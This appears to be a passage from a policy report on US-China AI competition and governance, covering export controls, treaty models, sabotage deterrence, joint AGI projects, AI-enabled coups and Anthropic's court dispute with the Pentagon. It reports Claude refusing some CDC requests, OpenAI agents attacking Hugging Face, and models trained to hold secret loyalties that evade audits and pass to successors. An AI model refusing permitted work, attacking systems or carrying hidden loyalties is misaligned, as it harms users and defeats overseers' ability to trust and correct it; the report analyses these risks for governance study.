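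The argument also assumes that being overtaken would be very damaging, which is less likely if followers keep catching up within months, as they have so far.

### Export controls and distillation

The United States tries to widen its lead by restricting the chips that China can buy. In November, Bessent said the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

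Scarce compute limits the size of Chinese companies' training runs and the number of experiments they can do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argued that export controls therefore give democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. But the controls provide safety only if companies use the buffer that way instead of using it to get further ahead.

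Controls may also undermine a future agreement. According to Bessent, China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If controls lead China to make advanced chips itself, inspectors will need China's permission to count those chips at the factory.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps Chinese companies make up for scarce compute because it saves much of the work of discovering how to produce those answers. It is hard to stop because a company can spread its questions over thousands of accounts that look like ordinary customers. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main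 reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

If the official is right, the case against slowing down is weaker. Suppose American companies with a three-month lead pause for nine months. Chinese companies can catch up in three months by copying existing American models, but after that they have to rely on their own research. If that halves their speed, they end the pause three months ahead instead of six.

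The United States could also offer chips as part of a deal. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any deal in which the US relaxes export controls in return for Chinese safety promises. China could break its promises and still keep the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a better exchange, in which inspectors verify how the buyer uses exported chips and the United States replaces some of its broad bans with narrower rules. American companies would earn more, and China would get chips for civilian work. But the technology for these checks isn't ready.

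### Does China want a race?

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives a Chinese perspective on the talks. Xiao, who helps run an international security centre at Tsinghua University, sees growing agreement on safety. Xi Jinping devoted one of the four main parts of his speech at a July conference in Shanghai to safety, and the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have discussed AGI and the need to evaluate it safely. Xiao adds that an open Chinese model made by Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

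Xiao thinks both governments contradict themselves. The United States wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. China asks for technical talks but hasn't published a clear agenda, so the United States has proposed many of the topics. Xiao asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The United States imposed such measures before the Shenzhen round.

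Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They also expect further American restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Anyone who holds this view has little reason to accept a slowdown, since it would look like a worried United States trying to keep its lead. But Fudan University (2026), in its assessment of the May summit, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

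These sources don't show whether China's leaders are committed to reaching superintelligence first, as some American arguments assume, or would give up the chance. According to Baker and colleagues, the American and Chinese governments have both backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. A Chinese leader who saw Washington do this could reverse the argument about America's lead and say that China can't risk slowing down at all because it is behind.

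Even two governments that wanted limits would disagree about where to set them. A common ceiling would favour China, because the United States is ahead and would have to stop first while China caught up. If both slowed by the same percentage, the United States would keep its lead. Agreement may be easier if neither side is confident of winning, because a ceiling would then protect both from losing the race.

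### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that rivals can accept unequal cuts. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, four years after Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

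Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched them being destroyed and could visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. They also lived beside one missile factory in each country and checked what left it. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a legal long-range missile, and one of its stages looked much like part of a banned missile, so American inspectors measured large shipments and could X-ray some of them. Inspectors at a data centre would face a similar problem, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work.

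Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. The agreement eliminated a whole class of weapons and lasted three decades, but it couldn't stop either side from leaving once its leaders wanted to.

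### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. In 1992 Russia's president admitted that the military had caused the deaths. Negotiators spent years on a system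 of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets.

Inspections can't explain the whole difference between these treaties. The INF ban left both countries with thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have gained them little. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending, whereas Soviet leaders in the 1970s apparently suspected that the United States was still making biological weapons too. But without inspections, each side had to rely on its suspicions about the other.

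AI has features of both cases:

| | INF missiles | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count them? | Yes | Not reliably | They can count chips, but not copies of a model |
| Does the equipment have peaceful uses? | Few | Many | Almost all of it does |
| Can a state prove it has destroyed them? | Yes | Only partly | It can destroy chips, but may keep a copy of the weights |
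| What could a cheat gain? | Little | Uncertain | Possibly a decisive lead |

Large training runs are currently relatively easy to monitor, like missiles, because they need thousands of chips from a few suppliers. As algorithms improve and smaller sites become sufficient, AI development will become harder to monitor, more like biological weapons.

Cheating on an AI agreement could also bring an advantage faster. If a state trains in secret for four months before inspectors notice, and its rival needs two months to restart its own programme, the cheating state gains six months of progress. If research were moving twice as fast as it does today, that would equal a year of progress at today's pace. An AI agreement therefore needs quicker detection than the INF Treaty did, and a way for the other side to respond at once.

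### Narrow bans on shared dangers

The most modest approach is to forbid only what neither government wants anyone to do. Xiao suggests starting with terrorists and criminals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The two governments could name types of infrastructure that deserve special protection and publish voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber operations they consider unacceptable. Chen reported for Reuters that, before the September talks, the United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI.

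Rules to stop criminals from misusing AI require little trust between rival states. China, for example, has its own reasons to stop a criminal group from using AI to make a virus, whatever the United States does. Gewirtz and Sheehan argue in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss.

The main objection to narrow bans is that they don't limit the race itself. A company could obey every ban on misuse while rushing to build a system it can't control. Bans on what governments do are also hard to enforce. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial advantage. Security researchers saw such hacking decline at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

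Supporters can reply that modest agreements sometimes make larger ones easier. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The crisis probably did more to produce that treaty than the hotline. But governments that already have working contacts can act faster when a crisis makes them willing to do more.

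### A treaty against premature superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop the race itself, by keeping everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Its main thresholds are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
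| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at monitored sites |

The limits are very low. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the main limit of 10^24. Existing models could stay in use, but developers couldn't train similar ones from scratch. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the main limit, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could hardly break it by accident.

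Better algorithms would make even those small groups more dangerous over time, so the draft also restricts research that would make advanced AI cheaper to train or weaken verification. This is probably its hardest rule to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, but two mathematicians may need only a whiteboard to develop a better algorithm. The same algorithm could also make medical software cheaper.

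The obvious objection to the treaty is that neither government would sign it. It would stop them from developing what may be their most valuable technology and require them to admit foreign inspectors. It would also delay medical and scientific benefits, possibly for decades if the safety problem proved very hard.

Scher and colleagues can reply that governments would find the treaty attractive if they came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the winner. Each side would then prefer restraint if it trusted the other, as in the stag hunt. Baker and colleagues point out that the September 11 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis led to deep cooperation quite quickly. A treaty drafted in advance would save governments time after a similar shock. But it would help only if the shock came while limits could still work, and if people on both sides drew the same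 conclusion from it.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that states won't trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if a state seems close to AI dominance, it should expect rivals to sabotage its AI projects. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

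A worried state would begin with spying and warnings. It could then use cyberattacks to corrupt a training run or damage equipment, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is a partial precedent. It wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. The threat alone is meant to deter states from making a reckless bid for superintelligence.

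Critics object that nobody knows when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and an ordinary commercial training run may look much like a bid for dominance. A rational state would attack only if

p × q × D > C,

where p is the chance that sabotage works, q is the chance that the project would otherwise give the rival dominance, D is the damage from that dominance, and C is the expected cost of retaliation. If D is 100, C is 20 and sabotage works half the time, the state should attack only if it thinks q is above 40%. If the rival keeps copies of its work at many sites and p falls to 10%, the state shouldn't attack even if it is certain about q. The threat then deters nobody, unless the rival thinks its opponent might attack irrationally.

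A frightened state could also make the opposite mistake and start a war over a project that would never have succeeded. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND argued in 2025 that, for reasons like these, the proposal could make the competition less stable.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states already have the motive and means for sabotage, so the choice is whether their dangerous standoff has known rules. They recommend that states explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that show a project isn't a bid for dominance. These steps would reduce the risk of a mistake, but the two governments would have to negotiate the same thresholds and inspections as they would for a treaty, so deterrence doesn't remove the need for an agreement.

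## Would a single or government-led project be more trustworthy?

Rivals that can't trust each other to slow down could instead pool their staff, chips and models in one project, run by one government or several. OpenAI's Charter moves in this direction by promising to help a careful rival that is close to AGI. A single project would end the race but leave nobody to keep the project in check.

### What a merger would gain

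In Gan's model, a company with no competitors would be far more willing to slow down than three companies racing one another. But three companies under a common rule would be just as willing as the single company. So if a government can make every company obey a speed limit, merging them adds no safety in this model. The case for a merger is that one project may be easier to supervise than several.

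A merger also ends the race only if everyone joins. An American project would still have Chinese competitors, though it might have a bigger lead over them than the American companies have over each other. Suppose that, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger increases the leader's advantage over its nearest rival from 0.05 to 0.3, and enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1 because the rivals are now states. The leader's safety level then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls from 90% to 70%. If China merged its own companies in response and cut the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster would return to 90%.

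### What a merger would remove

Merging AI companies into a single project would weaken checks that competition now provides. Researchers who distrust their employer can join a competitor, and customers can switch to one. One company's AI can also defend people against another's, as Z.ai's model did when it helped contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

*AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers how much power the first project to build superintelligence could have. The project might quickly automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could then choose whether to hand power back. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on AI research accelerating very quickly. If competitors kept catching up within months, the leading project would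 have much less freedom.

A merger is worth it if

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × C > (rise in the chance of a power grab) × G,

where C is how bad a catastrophe would be and G is how bad it would be if a small group seized power. Suppose a merger cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Someone who thinks a power grab would be half as bad as a catastrophe should accept a rise of up to 20 points in its probability, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should accept only 10. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but a project's design can change both.

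### Five designs

In a *national project*, one state owns the models and decides who may use them. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A government can guard model weights with its own intelligence agencies, and it doesn't need to satisfy investors. But rival states could see the project as a bid for dominance, and foreigners would have no right to any of its benefits.

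CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, belongs to its member states. Richer members pay more, but each has one vote on its council. CERN's founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to make its results public. This arrangement would suit research on how to control AI, which is most useful when everyone has it. It would suit a frontier model less well, because publishing the weights would make them available to criminals, and the United States is unlikely to accept the same vote as a country with no AI industry.

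*Intelsat*, a consortium that ran communications satellites, gave more votes to members that invested more. The United States could have built such a system alone, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*, but it shared ownership while keeping most of the control:

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 61% at first, with a floor of 50.6% | No more than 40% |
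| Other votes | Western Europe 30.5%; Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5% | Based on each member's use of the system |
| Major decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points from others | Two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Could the US act alone? | No | No |
| Could the US block a decision? | Yes | Only if it held over a third of the votes and at least three other governors also objected |

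The 50.6% floor came from a rule that let new members take up to 17% of the total, with the founders giving up shares in proportion. By the 1980s the American share was about a quarter.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests the satellite consortium as a model for building AGI, without claiming that it is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. A more detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would start with a small group of democracies, give the United States 52% of the votes and ban frontier training outside the project. According to the paper, there would probably be less racing than among regulated private companies, but more danger that someone would abuse concentrated power. The paper also describes this design as more feasible than a project led by the United Nations, though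 less legitimate and less likely to include China.

Intelsat's history supports the idea that a dominant country will share control to get partners. But the United States kept its majority for almost nine years. If automated research gave an AI project a decisive lead within two years, a promise to share control later might be worthless. An American company, Comsat, also managed the satellites in the early years. In an AI project, other members' votes would give them even less power if the United States held all the weights and data centres, so the 52% proposal would spread control of both.

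An *exclusive multinational laboratory* would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed one in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, with a moratorium on such work everywhere else. It would do the most to end the race but would also need the most verification, because one hidden project could overtake a laboratory that was deliberately going slowly.

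Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model in which companies still develop AI but are open to investors from all over the world, including foreign governments. The host government sets safety rules, and the companies strengthen their own governance and get better protection against seizure of their property. The model could involve one company or many. In a later version, Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* summarises his argument that the model would be robust because it relies on property rights already tested in practice.

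Anthropic's share offering shows how far AI development is from broad control today. Ordinary shareholders can profit from Anthropic's success but can't outvote its founders. People too poor to buy shares would get neither profits nor votes, even under a fairer charter.

| Design | Owners | Who votes | Who gets access | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One state | Its officials | Whoever the state chooses | Its leader, or its legislature by cutting funds |
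| CERN model | Member states | Members, one vote each | Everyone, through publication | The members' council |
| Intelsat model | Members, by investment | Members, by investment | Paying customers, including non-members | Members with enough votes |
| Exclusive laboratory | Member states | Members, under rules yet to be negotiated | Members, and others if members agree | The members |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, as the charter allows | Customers | Directors or the host government |

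The Intelsat model offers the best balance if the largest member can't act alone and doesn't hold everything the project needs to operate, but negotiating it could take years. A shared limit on how fast separate companies develop AI would preserve more of today's checks and could start sooner.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Even dictators need soldiers and officials who will follow orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

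In *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. They are concerned with AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They write that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. There are three main dangers.

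The first is open loyalty to leaders. If an army replaced soldiers with AI systems that always obeyed its commander, the commander would no longer need anyone else's consent. This would require no hacking or deception, since customers usually want AI that does what they ask.

A second danger is that a chief executive, a few engineers or a foreign spy could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally for everyone else. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Armies and ministries might adopt these models without knowing about the loyalty. Auditors can't rely on finding it, because in the hidden-objective experiment the team without access to the weights or training data failed to find the objective.

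The third is exclusive access. Leaders of a project with much better AI than anyone else's could set millions of copies to work on planning a coup, while anyone who might resist had only weaker models. Companies that keep their best models internal already give a few people some exclusive access, and automated research would make that access more valuable.

A simple calculation shows why needing fewer people matters. If each of n participants independently has a chance q of exposing a plot, it stays secret with probability

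(1 − q)^n.

If q is 0.5%, a plot that needs 1,000 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 20 has a 90% chance. The exact figures don't mean much, because real conspirators influence one another and choose people they trust, but the difference is large.

A single project would, by definition, make exclusive access more likely. It would also make a secret loyalty more dangerous, because every army and ministry might depend on the same model. But inspectors would have only one place to search. Merging projects would reduce this danger only if the inspectors were independent of the project's leaders.

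### Safeguards against a coup, and objections to them

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, technical measures to enforce those rules and a wider distribution of power. They say models should refuse to help anyone take power illegally, even the head of the organisation that made them. They want developers to secure the training process and audit models for secret loyalties. They also say governments should avoid putting one person in charge of most military AI, and several independent groups should have access to the strongest capabilities.

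One objection is that a model that overrules its leaders is partly outside human control. It could also misjudge the situation. For example, it might mistake a lawful government's defence of parliament for a coup and refuse to help. This is a conflict between two conditions for broadly beneficial AI. Developers could limit the problem by training models to refuse only in clear cases, and then to report the order instead of acting against the person who gave it. Soldiers already have a similar duty to refuse obviously illegal orders.

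Another objection is that sharing strong capabilities helps terrorists as well as democratic institutions. But courts, legislatures and opposition parties could use a model to investigate the government without having its weights, through a controlled service that blocked requests for help building weapons.

Some people think AI seizing power for itself is a more serious threat than people using AI to seize power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the two threats are connected. Plotters would have to trust AI with enough power to carry out a coup and would have few people to watch it, so their attempt could make it easy for misaligned AI to take over. If so, safeguards against coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

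### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US military gives some evidence of how a state behaves when a developer's restrictions get in its way. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance.

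On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to label the company a danger while also treating it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He formally designated Anthropic a risk on March 3, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

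Lawfare, a legal publication, knew of no earlier case in which the government had used either law against an American company. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk under the law? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
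| Was Anthropic one? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish it for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, afterwards |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The different statutes explain much of the conflict between the rulings, but not the courts' disagreement about motive. Judge Rita Lin, in California, pointed to officials' repeated complaints about Anthropic's public statements and to the years in which the same restrictions had caused no alarm. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract.

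The judges also emphasised different technical facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the military's requests, and can't change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's answer that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the military can't use old versions forever. Both points are correct, so Anthropic can't switch off Claude during a battle but can influence what the next version will refuse to do.

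In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law as covering deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

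### Should an elected state decide?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses. A company that decided which operations its AI would support would have power that nobody voted to give it. The secret-loyalty argument applies to companies too, because a general can't easily tell what a vendor has trained into a model.

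The concern had some practical basis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, though the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested the military could phone for permission to make an exception to its restrictions, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

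These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy AI elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. They don't justify banning contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. A government lawyer conceded at a July hearing that the Secretary's power didn't extend that far (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). The word "lawful" is also a weaker assurance than it seems, because the executive branch decides first what the law permits, sometimes in secret, and courts may take years to correct it.

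The dispute shows that the government wanted to decide for itself how Claude was used and was willing to seriously damage a company that refused. It doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. The company's refusal had limited effect, because OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. But the public learned about the demand because a rich company resisted it and went to court. If the government had built the model itself, there would have been no contract to argue over.

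### Holding a government developer to account

A legislature can refuse to pay for a project, but only if its members know what they are paying for. Congress provided about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, though very few members knew its purpose. Harry Truman, who led a Senate investigation into war spending, agreed in 1943 not to look into the project and learned the details only after he became president in 1945.

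Congress has more formal rights now, but those rights don't guarantee it useful information. One of the supply-chain laws required Hegseth to notify congressional committees. He did, but Lin found that his letters didn't describe what less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered. For a government AI project, Congress could release money in stages and require test results before each one. Committees would need technical staff with security clearances, because members who hear a secret briefing can't ask outside experts whether it makes sense.

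Courts can order a government to stop, as Lin did, but they are slow and often defer to the executive on national security. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing military AI during an active conflict. The appeals court's final ruling came more than six months after the designation.

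A court can also act only if someone brings a case. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford lawyers. People watched by a secret AI system might never find out. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that it was likely to affect them. A few months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how extensive American surveillance was. A law could help by letting a public advocate with a security clearance sue on behalf of people who don't know the government has harmed them.

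Published rules for model behaviour would give everyone a standard to check models against. A government could state whose orders its models follow, which orders they refuse, and what happens when two officials give conflicting instructions. It could keep military details secret but still promise that no model will help to spy on opposition politicians or cancel an election. Auditors with security clearances could test whether a model follows the rules, and use hashes to confirm that officials were using the model they had tested. Published rules can't prove that a model has no secret loyalty, but an employee who saw someone training a model to have one would know that this was forbidden and could prove to others that it was.

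A secret project can still be inspected, but secrecy makes the choice of inspectors more important. US government departments have inspectors general who can read classified files, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. The president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, during that official's 15-year term. An AI inspector with similar protection would be more independent, provided the law also gave the inspector's office access to military and intelligence projects. The GAO has often had difficulty getting such access.

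A joint project could let its inspectors stop the work as well as report on it. Its members could encrypt the model weights and divide the key among, say, five countries, so that at least three had to agree before anyone could run the model. No single leader could then order its use. But this works only if nobody has an unencrypted copy, so the members would have to control the computers from the first day of training.
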